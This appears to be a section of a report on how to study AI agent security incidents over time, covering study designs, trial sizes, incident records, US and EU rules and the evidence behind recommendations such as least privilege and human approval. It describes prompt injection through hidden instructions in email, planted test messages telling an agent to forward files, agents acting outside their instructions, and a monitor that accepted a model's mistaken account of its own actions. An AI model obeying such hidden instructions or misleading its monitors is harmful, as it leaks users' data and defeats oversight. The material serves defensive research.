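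The registry contains only 81 harmful events involving generative agents from 2022 to early September 2026, which makes the 88% look even stranger. If most organisations had an incident within a single year, nearly all of those incidents must have stayed out of public view. The survey may also have counted many events that the registry would have left out. Both explanations are probably partly right. A survey could help to separate them by asking organisations to report only confirmed incidents, the harm each one caused, and how many agents they were running at the time.

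## What long-term studies would have to look like

In a long-term study, researchers start with agents that are working normally and wait to see which fail, rather than working backwards from a failure as in an incident report. They therefore have to decide beforehand exactly what they will follow.

### A model, a deployment, an office or a control

For the email agent, researchers could follow the model, the deployment, the whole office, or a control such as the incoming mail filter. The model is the easiest of these to identify, but it is the worst choice for a long-term study because a successor may replace it within months.

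A deployment can continue through several changes of model, so researchers need a rule for when it stops being the same deployment. They might treat it as the same while it does the same job for the same owner, and log every new model, prompt or permission as an event in its history. Without such a rule, an office could shut down a troublesome agent and start a replacement under another name, and the study would miss any later problems.

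A study of the whole office would also catch agents that staff had started and forgotten, and incidents that spread from one agent to another. But an office-wide incident rate doesn't show which agents or settings caused the incidents.

For most security questions, long-term studies would do best to track a control, such as filtering mail or having a person approve payments. Advice to offices is largely about controls, and researchers can follow the same one across many offices and models. Such studies have not been done on a large scale. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, Sanmi Koyejo acknowledges that nobody has yet run large longitudinal comparisons of incident rates between organisations that use technically specific frameworks and those that rely on broader governance. Koyejo leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab,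 which contributed to a briefing from the consortium behind one such specific framework, AIUC-1, so he had little reason to overlook evidence in its favour.

Models change so fast that a year-long study of one model may be obsolete by the time it comes out. Researchers could address this by repeating the study as models change, as public health researchers do with influenza vaccines. Manufacturers regularly update these vaccines to match the strains in circulation, so researchers measure their effectiveness again every season. American estimates have ranged from about 10% to about 60%. One season's result would have been a poor guide to the next, but the whole series shows what a flu vaccine usually achieves and how far it can fall short.

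The comparison suits some controls better than others. When an office changes models, it can keep a rule that a person must approve every payment, but it loses the old model's training against hidden instructions. Researchers should therefore log which models each control ran with. If a mail filter halved incidents under five successive models, an office would have fairly good grounds to expect it to help with the sixth, at least until attackers learned to beat the filter.

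### Five designs

| Design | Question | Data | Comparison | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated fixed tests | Do new versions resist the same attacks better? | Test results for every version | New and old versions, run in the same week | Developers tune agents to the tests |
| Continuous decoys and planted messages | Are attacks changing, and do people notice failures? | Attacks on decoys, and what happens to each planted message | The same decoys and messages, month after month | Planted messages differ from real attacks |
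| Cohort with logged exposure | How often do incidents happen in use, and when? | Incidents and active agent-months | Early and late months, or deployments with different features | Careful organisations are more likely to join and stay |
| Staggered introduction of a control | Does the control help as it spreads? | Incidents per team per month | Teams with the control and teams still waiting, in the same month | Waiting teams change their behaviour early |
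| Randomised assignment of a control | Does the control cause a fall in incidents? | Incidents in each group | Groups that differ only by chance | People bypass the control or adopt it on their own |

### Repeated tests and planted messages

The email agent's developer could run the same 200 hostile messages whenever the model, prompt or permissions change. Suppose the agent fails on 12% of them in March and 6% in June. The new version may be better, or an update to the scoring software may have changed the results. Running the March version again in June would help to show which. The agent has probably improved if the old version still fails on 12%, but a drop to 6% would probably mean that the test has changed.

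This design works only if developers keep old versions available to researchers. Access to old versions was already a problem when METR updated its time horizons. The ROGUE-AI replays and the reruns of attacks from the late-2025 competition come close to this design, but neither is a regular series yet.

Companies could produce such a series as a by-product of ordinary testing. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the security company 1Password, recommends in the same article that every model update, prompt change or reconfiguration should automatically trigger a predefined set of attacks, with experts investigating only meaningful differences. Koyejo's lab found that automated attack selection reduced computing costs by 42–58% compared with simpler methods. But the results are not comparable if a program selects different attacks each time. A sensible compromise is to keep a fixed core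 of attacks for comparison and add a fresh set, written by attackers who adapt to the current version, to find weaknesses that the core misses.

Developers will also learn a fixed set of attacks if they can see it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions that NIST, the American standards institute, launched a testbed in the summer of 2026 that measures model performance on data kept from developers. An independent body could keep a set of attacks from developers in the same way.

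Planted messages would let researchers run the test continuously, and would also test the people around the agent. Every week, researchers could send the office's agent a few harmless messages with hidden instructions to forward a dummy file to an address the researchers control. They would record whether the agent obeyed, whether anyone noticed, and how long it took. Decoy servers serve a similar purpose for attacks from outside, and security teams already use related traps for agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that new American guidance recommends "canaries" to catch agents that have left their intended boundaries.

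Planted messages can also help researchers estimate how many real incidents the office misses, because the researchers know how many failures they have provoked. Suppose staff notice 12 of 20 planted failures and report six real incidents over the same year. If real failures are equally easy to notice, there were about ten of them (6 divided by 0.6). With only 20 planted failures, the true share that staff notice could plausibly be from 39% to 78%, so the number of real incidents could be about 8 to 16. The range would be wider if it also allowed for chance in how many real incidents staff noticed. The estimate will be too low if real attackers hide their activity better than the researchers do.

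### Following agents in use

A cohort study measures how often agents come to harm in ordinary work, which tests can't do. Researchers could recruit 500 offices before each one switches on its email agent, then record incidents and activity every month. They could learn whether incidents cluster in the first weeks, when permissions are badly set, or build up later as the agent's memory grows and staff stop checking.

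If a study enrolls offices whose agents have already been running for eleven months, it misses the offices that gave up on theirs after a bad third month. Researchers can reduce this bias by recruiting offices when they first deploy an agent and by finding out why offices leave the study. They have less control over who volunteers, and an office that agrees to have its incidents counted probably takes more care than most.

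Among published studies of agents, the fieldwork in the university's security operations centre comes closest to this design, although it covered one organisation and measured use, not incidents. Banstola and colleagues cite an earlier study that collected 3,090 queries from 45 security analysts over ten months, so it is feasible to follow a security team's use of AI for most of a year. Their own work shows why a baseline matters. They estimate that the agent saved its heaviest users 30–50% of the time they spent on a ticket, but they compared logged times with the analysts' own reports of how long manual work took. A security study would have stronger evidence if it logged incidents for some months before the agent was deployed.

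### Introducing a control in stages or by lot

An organisation that plans to give everyone a new control can better measure its effect by introducing it gradually. Suppose a company has 40 teams with email agents and wants staff to confirm any message that goes outside the company. Ten teams get the rule in January, ten in April, ten in July and ten in October, in random order. If the supplier replaces the model in May, the change affects teams with and without the rule at the same time, so researchers can separate its effect from the rule's. They couldn't do this if every team had started using the rule in May.

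The order has to be random because managers would otherwise tend to start with the teams that worry them most. Teams that are still waiting may also hear about the rule and become more careful, which would make the rule look less useful than it is. If each team has a 10% chance of an incident in a year, 40 teams will have only about four incidents a year, so the company would have to count something more frequent, such as planted messages that get through.

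Economists have already used the staggered design to study AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* covers about 5,000 customer-support workers. About 1,600 of them received an AI assistant at different times during the study, and most never received it. The study measured productivity, which is recorded for every worker every day.

Randomised assignment gives the clearest evidence about cause. Researchers could recruit 860 offices and randomly give 430 of them a new mail filter, while the rest keep their existing protection. They should randomise whole offices rather than individual employees, because when an office shares one agent, blocking a message in one inbox also protects colleagues who don't have the filter. They should also count each office in the group it was assigned to, even if it later turns the filter off. If half the offices given the filter turn it off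 because it blocks invoices, it gives less protection in practice, and the result should reflect that.

In a 2025 trial that did not cover security, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed it had made them faster. Staff could misjudge a security control just as badly, so a study would need to measure the control's effects rather than rely on their impressions.

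### How many offices a trial needs

The number of offices depends mostly on how rare incidents are. Suppose p₁ is the yearly probability that an office without the control has at least one incident, and p₂ is the probability for an office with it. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power). The number of offices needed in each group is then approximately

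n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. If the control reduces the probability from 10% to 5%, this gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 offices per group.

| Fall in yearly incident probability | Time each office is observed | Offices per group | Offices with an incident, both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
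| From 10% to 5% | 12 months | About 430 | About 65 |
| From 10% to 5% | 1 month | About 5,060 | About 66 |
| From 1% to 0.5% | 12 months | About 4,670 | About 70 |

The last column shows that a trial needs about 65 to 70 offices with at least one incident to detect a halving of rare incidents, however the researchers divide the observation between offices and months. The Agent Incident Registry contains only 81 harmful events involving generative agents from more than four years of public sources, which together would barely be enough for one trial of one control.

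The one-month and one-year trials also need almost the same total observation, a little over 5,000 office-months per group. A researcher with access to 10,000 offices might therefore prefer the one-month trial, but it needs far more offices if incidents are discovered late. If incidents take an average of three months to be discovered and the researchers stop looking when the trial ends, the one-year trial needs about 570 offices per group and the one-month trial about 34,000. The one-month trial also couldn't show whether attackers would learn to beat the filter in later months.

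Smaller effects take much larger trials to detect. Detecting a fall in the incident rate from 10% to 8% takes about 3,210 offices per group for a year. A trial with 430 offices per group could therefore find no significant difference even if the filter prevents a fifth of all incidents.

Some failures that affect many offices at once distort a trial less than a study that estimates a single incident rate. A faulty model update harms offices in both groups, so it need not distort the difference between them. But if all 430 filters come from one supplier, an attacker who gets past one may get past them all, which harms only the group with filters. The result then depends heavily on whether this happens before the trial ends.

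Trials can be much smaller if they count more frequent events. If the filter reduces the share of planted messages that fool the agent from 30% to 20%, about 290 messages per group would be enough to detect the difference, assuming the results are independent. But the office cares about losses, and a filter that stops more planted messages may not stop the attack that causes a loss. It would make sense to use planted messages to choose which controls to test in a large trial.

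### The minimum record

All five designs depend on records that offices and suppliers would have to start keeping before anything goes wrong.

| Record | For the email agent | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Model, prompt, tools and add-ons, with the date of each change | To know which version a result applies to |
| Permissions | Which mailboxes it can open, and whether staff approve its replies | To separate a less secure agent from one with more access |
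| Exposure | Messages handled, and months in which the agent actually ran | To calculate an incident rate |
| Attempted attacks | Hostile messages that arrived, including those the filter stopped | To separate better defences from fewer attacks |
| Near misses | A contract addressed to a stranger that a colleague stopped in time | To have enough events to compare |
| Dates | When an event began, when an alert came, and when someone understood it | To allow for late discovery |

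A long-term study would have to count failed attacks as well as successful ones, though failed attacks are easy to overlook because they do no harm. Suppose an office's incidents fall from eight one year to four the next, while the hostile messages it receives fall from 800 to 200. The agent now fails against 2% of them instead of 1%, so it has become easier to attack even though the office suffers less harm. The office can count only the attacks that a person or a system recognises, but an undercount would still be useful if the way of recognising them stayed the same.

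In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published an official definition of a near miss in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, their voluntary guidance on agents that act outside their instructions. The title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence". The guidance defines a near miss as an event that didn't become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. Two offices could easily apply this definition differently, so a study would need worked examples and a second person to check a sample of the decisions.

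A rise in reported near misses can also be good news, if it means staff are looking harder. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in NIST's workshops on monitoring raised the related problem of Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. If the office's managers reward teams for having few near misses, the teams will probably report fewer of them.

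The guidance's definition of a "control incident" is a more serious limitation for security studies. It covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards, and the guidance treats anything an agent does because of a prompt injection as instructed. This suits studies of whether agents break rules without being instructed to, but an office that used only this definition would not count an email agent that sent a contract to an attacker because it followed a hidden message. Researchers should record the harm and the cause separately, so that they can count uninstructed actions, prompt injections or both.

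Long-term studies would also need records that can be linked to one another. Rao and colleagues found that organisations struggle to combine logs when the parts of a system run in different places, and that identifiers for agents are neither standard nor mature. A NIST workshop in May 2026 called for common formats and detailed records of models, agents, identities and outside suppliers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

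### Privacy, consent and attackers who read the results

The minimum record is sensitive even if it contains no email text. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help outsiders identify its user. A study needs dates, but it can store the exact ones securely and publish only the months.

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standardised reports should replace free text with broad categories, each covering enough cases that no single one stands out. This protects the offices but makes rare events harder to study. If only one office in the cohort has made a false payment because of a poisoned memory, the system may have to merge that case with others or leave it out. Researchers could analyse the full data under supervision and publish the broad categories.

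Employees can agree to take part, as the analysts in the security centre did after the university's ethics board had approved the study, but the people who write to the office have no such opportunity. Researchers can reduce the intrusion by logging what the agent did with each message but not its contents, though an ethics board would still have to weigh the remaining intrusion against the study's value. Approval can also be slow, and one participant in NIST's workshops complained that organisations can take months to clear even studies that are exempt from full review. If a board approves a protocol that allows for changes of model, researchers won't have to apply again with each release.

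A trial also withholds a security control from some offices, which is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the control helps and when those offices keep their usual protection. Staggered introduction partly avoids this problem because every office eventually gets the control. Researchers who discover a theft must tell the office at once, even though the warning will change how the office behaves. This has little effect on the calculations above, because they count only whether each office had at least one incident.

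Attackers will also read the results. If researchers publish the messages that got past a filter, attackers can copy them before suppliers fix the weakness. Researchers could publish the incident rates promptly, hold back the messages until the weakness is fixed, and let an independent reviewer check the full data until then. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme may design attacks that it doesn't record. They also warn that someone could submit false reports and combine them with the published totals to work out what happened to a competitor. A study should therefore verify who is reporting and compare the reports with test messages it has planted itself.

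### American agencies and state laws

NIST is well placed to set standards for such studies, but it doesn't yet collect the data. Its workshop participants said some measurements require long-term tracking and named the overhead as a barrier. On 2 November 2026, NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, which lists monitoring, evidence collection and sharing incident information as areas for future work. The plans include possible updates to NIST's guidance on logs, but according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, they have no deadlines.

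The joint guidance of 16 October could produce data sooner. It recommends that developers keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs, including the actions that safeguards rejected, and voluntarily share incidents and near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. In National Law Review's summary, none of the ten practices includes counting the runs in which nothing went wrong, so the agencies might receive excellent accounts of individual failures and still be unable to calculate a failure rate.

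Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, is a little harsh in arguing that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance tells developers to notify the organisations whose systems their agents have compromised and to open channels for outside reports. But a developer can notify victims only after noticing the incident, and in one case Anthropic took more than six months to notice. A study that also recruited likely victims, such as companies that host software, could catch some incidents that developers miss.

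State laws are binding, unlike the federal guidance, but they cover only extreme events. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers an injury caused by loss of control over a model, for example, but not an email agent sending out a confidential contract. The state is due to publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, which may show a trend in the worst events. The Act also requires large developers to disclose how involved outside evaluators were in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require an independent audit.

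### European duties

The European Union comes closest to requiring long-term studies by law. Article 72 of its AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. According to Digital Policy Alert, both duties have applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices and toys.

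Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the new dates for the remaining rules on high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. It isn't clear how much monitoring regulators can enforce before then. Systems already in service on those dates will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The law may therefore exempt some of the longest-running deployments, which would be most useful to include in a long-term study.

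An agent that only sorts an office's mail would normally fall outside the high-risk category, while one that screens job applications would probably fall inside it. But Pustozerova and colleagues point out that Article 73 doesn't require even providers of high-risk systems to report weaknesses such as EchoLeak, which exposed data through Microsoft's assistant, unless they lead to one of the harms the Act defines. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but it doesn't specify fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegated tasks.

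Article 72 could fill some of these gaps, since it covers performance in general. But the proposed amendments to the Act listed by the Council of the EU include removing a prescribed common plan for this monitoring. If each provider chooses its own measures, one may count agent-months and another customers, and researchers will struggle to combine the results. Providers also have no general duty to publish what they collect.

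The Act treats general-purpose models separately. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request technical documents from their developers and run its own evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Office could use these powers to repeat a fixed set of tests on successive models. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. If similar events count in one year and not in the next, the totals can't show whether agents are becoming safer.

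Aviation offers a model for such duties. Pustozerova and colleagues note that EU rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting of aviation incidents, remove identifying details from the reports, and protect the people who file them from punishment. An employee who notices that the email agent has sent a contract to the wrong person is much more likely to report it under rules like these.

### Evaluators inside companies, and insurers

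Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company can see both the failures and the ordinary runs, which regulators and registries seldom can. They could define what counts as an incident at the start, take a random sample of runs each month and publish the rate. So far their access has been short. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI, and METR's agreement with Anthropic began with eight weeks. A standing arrangement of a year or more could follow several models. It would still cover mainly the company's own tests and products, and the evaluators would know little about what happened when customers used the agents.

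Insurers could fill part of that gap. They know which clients made no claim, so they can calculate claim rates, and they can ask the same questions at each policy renewal. National Law Review expects the new federal definitions to influence insurance questionnaires, which would make answers from different insurers easier to compare. An insurer could also test a control by offering it to randomly chosen clients at a discount.

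Insurance claims would still miss many incidents. If a policy pays only for losses above $10,000, a client has no reason to report a leaked contract that caused no measurable loss, and it may not report a larger loss if it expects its premium to rise. Clients who insure their agents may also differ from those who don't. An insurer could reduce these problems by asking clients to report near misses and active agent-months at renewal, and by promising not to raise the premium of any client that reports them honestly.

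## How far the evidence supports security recommendations

Offices are already deciding what their email agents may do, before anyone could complete a year-long trial of a mail filter. Doctors face a similar problem when they have to treat patients before good trials exist. Medicine has a way to show how much evidence supports each piece of advice, and people who write security advice for agents can use the same method.

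### Certainty and strength

More than 110 guideline organisations endorse the GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation) rating system, according to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*. Expert panels use it to rate the certainty of the evidence about a treatment's effects as high, moderate, low or very low. They separately rate the strength of the recommendation. A strong recommendation means that all or nearly all fully informed patients would choose the treatment. A weak or "conditional" one means that most would, but a minority with different priorities would not.

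Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel then considers whether the studies were biased, had too few cases, contradicted one another, or went unpublished when the results were disappointing. It also considers whether the evidence is indirect, meaning that it comes from patients or treatments other than the ones in question. Nearly all evidence about agents is indirect. An attack on a simulated mailbox, for example, is indirect evidence about a real one. The *Brazilian Public Health System protocol for the diagnosis, treatment, and clinical monitoring* of stroke explains that future research is unlikely to change a high-certainty finding but likely to have a major effect on a low-certainty one.

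Weak evidence should normally lead to a conditional recommendation. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) lists five situations in which GRADE allows a strong one anyway. The security examples in the table are illustrations.

| Situation | What the panel may strongly recommend | A security parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Life is at risk, and weak evidence suggests a treatment helps | The treatment | A person approves any payment large enough to bankrupt the office |
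| Two options seem to work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | The safer or cheaper option | A simple script, not an agent, sends the same report every Friday |
| The benefit is uncertain and the harm is well established | Avoiding the treatment | The office rejects an unproven filter that blocks many real invoices |
| Two options certainly work equally well, and one may be more harmful | Avoiding the possibly harmful option | An agent that only needs to read a calendar can't edit it |
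| The benefit is modest and a catastrophe is possible | Avoiding the treatment | An agent can't delete backups to save storage costs |

The World Health Organization used the first exception for avian influenza. It strongly recommended the drug oseltamivir based on indirect evidence from seasonal flu, because avian flu kills many patients and there was no effective alternative.

Panels often make such exceptions. In the eight Irish guidelines that Chong and colleagues studied, 96 of the 151 strong recommendations (64%) had only low-certainty or very low-certainty evidence, or no studies, behind them. Most of those with some evidence fitted one of the five situations, but none of the guidelines explained this. Earlier research suggests that some panels fear doctors will ignore conditional advice. Security advisers are probably also tempted to sound more certain than they are.

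The *ARDS Clinical Practice Guideline 2021*, on a form of acute lung failure, allows advice without a formal rating, called a "good practice statement", when indirect evidence makes the net benefit convincing and 90% of the panel agree. *Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines* says that panels sometimes rely on a measure's long and wide use without apparent harm. Security recommendations for AI agents can't rely on such a record because agents are too new.

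There seems to be no published GRADE rating of security advice for agents. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, mentions GRADE only as an example of how much more mature the process is in public health than in AI. The ratings below are therefore informal. No expert panel has reviewed them, and another reader could reasonably rate some of them one level higher or lower.

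### The agencies' advice

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American, Canadian, New Zealand and British partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether an agent is needed, since the organisation could automate a repetitive task more simply or stop doing it.

The agencies acknowledge that small differences in wording or scenario can change the results of current evaluations, and that evaluations can overlook critical problems. They say these weaknesses make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Until evaluation methods improve, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

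The agencies' advice, if taken literally, rules out the office's email agent, because a mailbox full of contracts is sensitive. A strong recommendation is easy to defend for an agent that controls a power station, where the benefit may be modest and the harm catastrophic. A conditional recommendation fits an ordinary mailbox better, because some well-informed offices would accept a small risk of a leaked contract to save several hours a day. The agencies wrote for governments and operators of critical infrastructure as well as for ordinary businesses, which may explain why they did not distinguish between these cases.

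They also recommend more than 100 individual practices without rating the evidence for each. An office with one part-time technician can't adopt them all, and the list gives little help in choosing. Agreement among experts from five countries is a good reason to take the advice seriously, but it isn't empirical evidence. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) treats expert agreement as the weaker indicator of the two, partly because experts may share the same biases.

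### Borrowing evidence from ordinary security

The agencies argue that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, so organisations should protect them within their existing security frameworks. If the agencies are right, organisations could use evidence from ordinary computer security while they wait for studies of agents.

Security recommendations have less evidence behind them than one might expect. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* argues that governments lack the measurements to tell whether cybersecurity is improving or which practices work best. Woods and Seymour (2024) tried to address part of this problem in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, a review of 18 studies that compared security controls with outcomes at real organisations facing real attackers. Eleven of the studies came from industry and seven from universities.

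Reducing the number of ways into a system had the most consistent results, followed by installing security updates quickly. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that "hardened" their systems, for example by turning off features they didn't need, were 5.58 times less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The figure was 2.92 for tight control of powerful accounts, 2.23 for monitoring computers and other devices, and 1.56 for filtering email. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, came last of eleven controls at 1.44.

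These numbers don't show that an office would cut its risk by the same factor if it adopted the control. Marsh tested one control at a time, and organisations that harden their systems probably do many other things well. In another study in the review, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it, although a second login code does nothing to recover locked files. Better-run organisations may be more likely to have both the codes and a recovery plan. Under GRADE, evidence like this would start at low certainty.

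Woods and Seymour both work for Coalition, an insurer whose data they use, but their conclusions don't obviously favour it. They point out that the best-supported measures are mostly routine work by IT staff, which is hard to sell.

How well these findings transfer to agents depends on the security control. Agents run on ordinary servers and use ordinary passwords, and IBM's testers found broad privileges and poor isolation, both familiar weaknesses, in the agent systems they examined. The evidence for hardening and for limiting powerful accounts should therefore transfer fairly well. Removing a tool that the email agent never uses, for example, is much like closing an unused network port.

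Other findings apply poorly to AI agents. Multi-factor authentication stops a thief who has stolen a password, but it doesn't stop a hidden instruction that works through an agent that has already logged in. Ordinary email filters look for signs such as dangerous links and attachments, so they can miss a prompt injection written as a polite sentence in plain English.

The evidence for fast patching is a good reason to install security fixes quickly, but not to accept every model or add-on update without testing it. Delaying a fix for the software around the agent leaves a known vulnerability open, as it would in any other program. But an office that installed every new version of an add-on immediately would have been among the first to receive the malicious release of postmark-mcp. A new model can also undo safeguards that engineers had fitted to the old one.

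The review reports that the number of internet addresses and domains that web hosting companies managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Agents may differ, but an office could improve its security more by switching off half of its little-used agents than by adding another filter to all its agents.

### Controls that still work when the agent fails

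If an office plans to keep an agent for a year, how a security control can stop working matters as much as how well it works today. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes deterministic controls, which apply a fixed rule every time, from probabilistic ones, such as classifiers that flag likely attacks. If the mail server blocks email to addresses outside an approved list, a compromised agent can't email a contract to a stranger, however clever the hidden message that compromised it. The rule works until somebody changes it or finds a way around it. A classifier can also fail if attackers find wording it misses, and human approval can fail if people stop reading what they approve.

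The Forum describes a "lethal trifecta" of capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data by hiding instructions in a message. An email agent normally has all three, but the office can protect it by removing or limiting one. It might let the agent read only mail from known senders, restrict it to one folder, or allow it to write only to approved recipients. Each restriction makes the agent less useful. For example, a sales team would get little use from an agent that can't read mail from unknown senders.

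Some newer designs try to preserve more of the agent's usefulness. CaMeL, which the Forum cites, turns the user's request into a small program in a restricted language. A separate interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so text from an incoming email can't silently become a command. Similar controls worked well in the ROGUE-AI replays, but those were a small set of simulations and don't provide a long-term record.

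Organisations can also combine controls, an approach known as defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection. The gain depends on whether the controls fail independently. Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% if their mistakes were independent, but still 10% if the same attacks fooled all three. Three filters built on one model may be closer to 10%. A fixed limit on recipients fails for other reasons, such as a technician's error, so it probably adds more protection than another filter would.

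Fixed limits can't prevent harm from actions the agent must be allowed to take to do its job. For example, an agent allowed to write to customers can quote the wrong price. Staff also loosen the limits over time by adding permissions to get through urgent work.

### Five recommendations, rated

The table rates five common recommendations. The certainty column shows how certain it is that each one reduces security incidents in long-term use, which is a harder test than whether it works in a laboratory.

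| Recommendation | Certainty | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Low | Strong |
| Human approval of high-impact actions | Very low | Strong for rare, irreversible actions; conditional for the rest |
| Gradual deployment | Very low | Conditional |
| Continuous monitoring | Low for finding incidents sooner; very low for preventing them | Strong for keeping logs; conditional for further tools |
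| A security framework or certificate | Very low | Conditional |

**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Nobody has measured how much this reduces incidents among deployed agents, and the insurance data on powerful accounts are indirect and observational. The recommendation can still be strong because the mechanism is clear. Nancy Wang of 1Password notes in Help Net Security that agents "simply cannot access what they were never granted". 1Password sells tools for managing credentials, but her point follows from how permissions work. A medical panel might well issue the recommendation as an ungraded good practice statement. It applies most clearly to access the agent doesn't use, because removing that has almost no downside. Removing access the agent does use involves a trade-off that different offices will decide differently.

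**Human approval** has weaker support. Woods and Seymour report no results on approving individual actions. The analysts in the university's security centre caught some of their agent's mistakes, but Claude Code users let more actions run without approval as they gained experience. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who click through requests without reading them may create an "illusion of oversight".

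Asking people for approval less often may help. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the same share applied to an email agent that makes 250 calls a day, an office that required approval only for irreversible actions would review about two requests a day instead of 250. The agencies advise that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and that any request to delete logs should wait for a person. For a payment that could ruin the office, a strong recommendation is reasonable despite the poor evidence, because one careful reader might prevent the loss and the check delays the payment by a minute. Requiring approval for routine replies would interrupt people for a doubtful benefit.

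**Gradual deployment** means starting an agent with little access and adding more over time. It limits the damage from early mistakes, but no study has compared it with a faster start. The early record is also a weak basis for deciding whether to add access. Suppose a company runs ten agents for three months and lets them draft replies but not send them. By the rule of three, 30 agent-months without an incident can't exclude an incident rate of 10% a month. They are also very little evidence of what will happen when the agents can send mail. A company that goes slowly should plan its next step around what the agent could damage, and treat the months without incidents as only slight reassurance. The recommendation is conditional because delay has drawbacks, and a careful company might reasonably skip gradual deployment for an agent that sorts newsletters.

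**Continuous monitoring** has somewhat better evidence from ordinary security. Two forms of it ranked third and fourth among Marsh's eleven controls, although intrusion detection did less well. Woods and Seymour found no basis for recommending one type of monitoring over another. Monitoring mainly limits how long an incident lasts. If a compromised agent leaks ten contracts a day, the office loses 20 contracts if somebody notices after two days and 900 if nobody notices for three months.

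Someone also has to act on the alert. AISI stopped its test runs within about an hour, while OpenAI's responders let a run continue. Keeping logs where the agent can't edit them, as the agencies advise, deserves a strong recommendation because it is fairly cheap and an office can't work out what to repair without logs. The benefit of buying an additional monitor that uses AI to judge the agent's behaviour is more speculative, especially since one of Anthropic's monitors accepted a model's mistaken account of what it was doing.

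**Frameworks and certificates** have the least direct support. Sanmi Koyejo acknowledged in March 2026 that nobody had yet run the large comparison of incident rates that would test them, and he considered the field "too nascent" for one. Koyejo also co-founded Virtue AI, which has published a case study on applying structured AI security controls at a financial firm, so his claims in favour of technical standards such as AIUC-1 warrant some caution.

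He reports that early adopters benefit from faster purchasing, clearer preparation for audits and less friction in regulated industries. These benefits may justify the price of a certificate for a company that sells agents, but they aren't evidence of fewer incidents. He also compares specific technical standards to multi-factor authentication, which he credits with reducing breaches in a way that general policy commitments could not. The studies that Woods and Seymour reviewed give this comparison only limited support. Multi-factor authentication prevented 99% of compromises of individual Microsoft accounts, but it had the weakest association with fewer claims when Marsh looked at whole organisations. Woods and Seymour suspect that patchy implementation explains part of the difference. A certificate that records only whether a control exists could miss this problem.

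Some evidence supports the basic measures that frameworks usually contain. One survey in the review linked six simple controls, including updates and a password policy, with a fall from 80% to 42% in the share of organisations reporting attacks. An office could adopt those six without buying a certificate. In a hypothetical test, Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme at least partly covered 98.5% of relevant weaknesses. But the test used invented companies, assumed prompt updates and selected weaknesses at random, while real attackers choose the weaknesses that suit them.

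### Whether to act before the evidence arrives

Governments have a harder choice than offices, because their rules apply to everyone and are slow to change. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but people may suffer serious harm while governments wait for conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", and their report takes no position on which policies to adopt.

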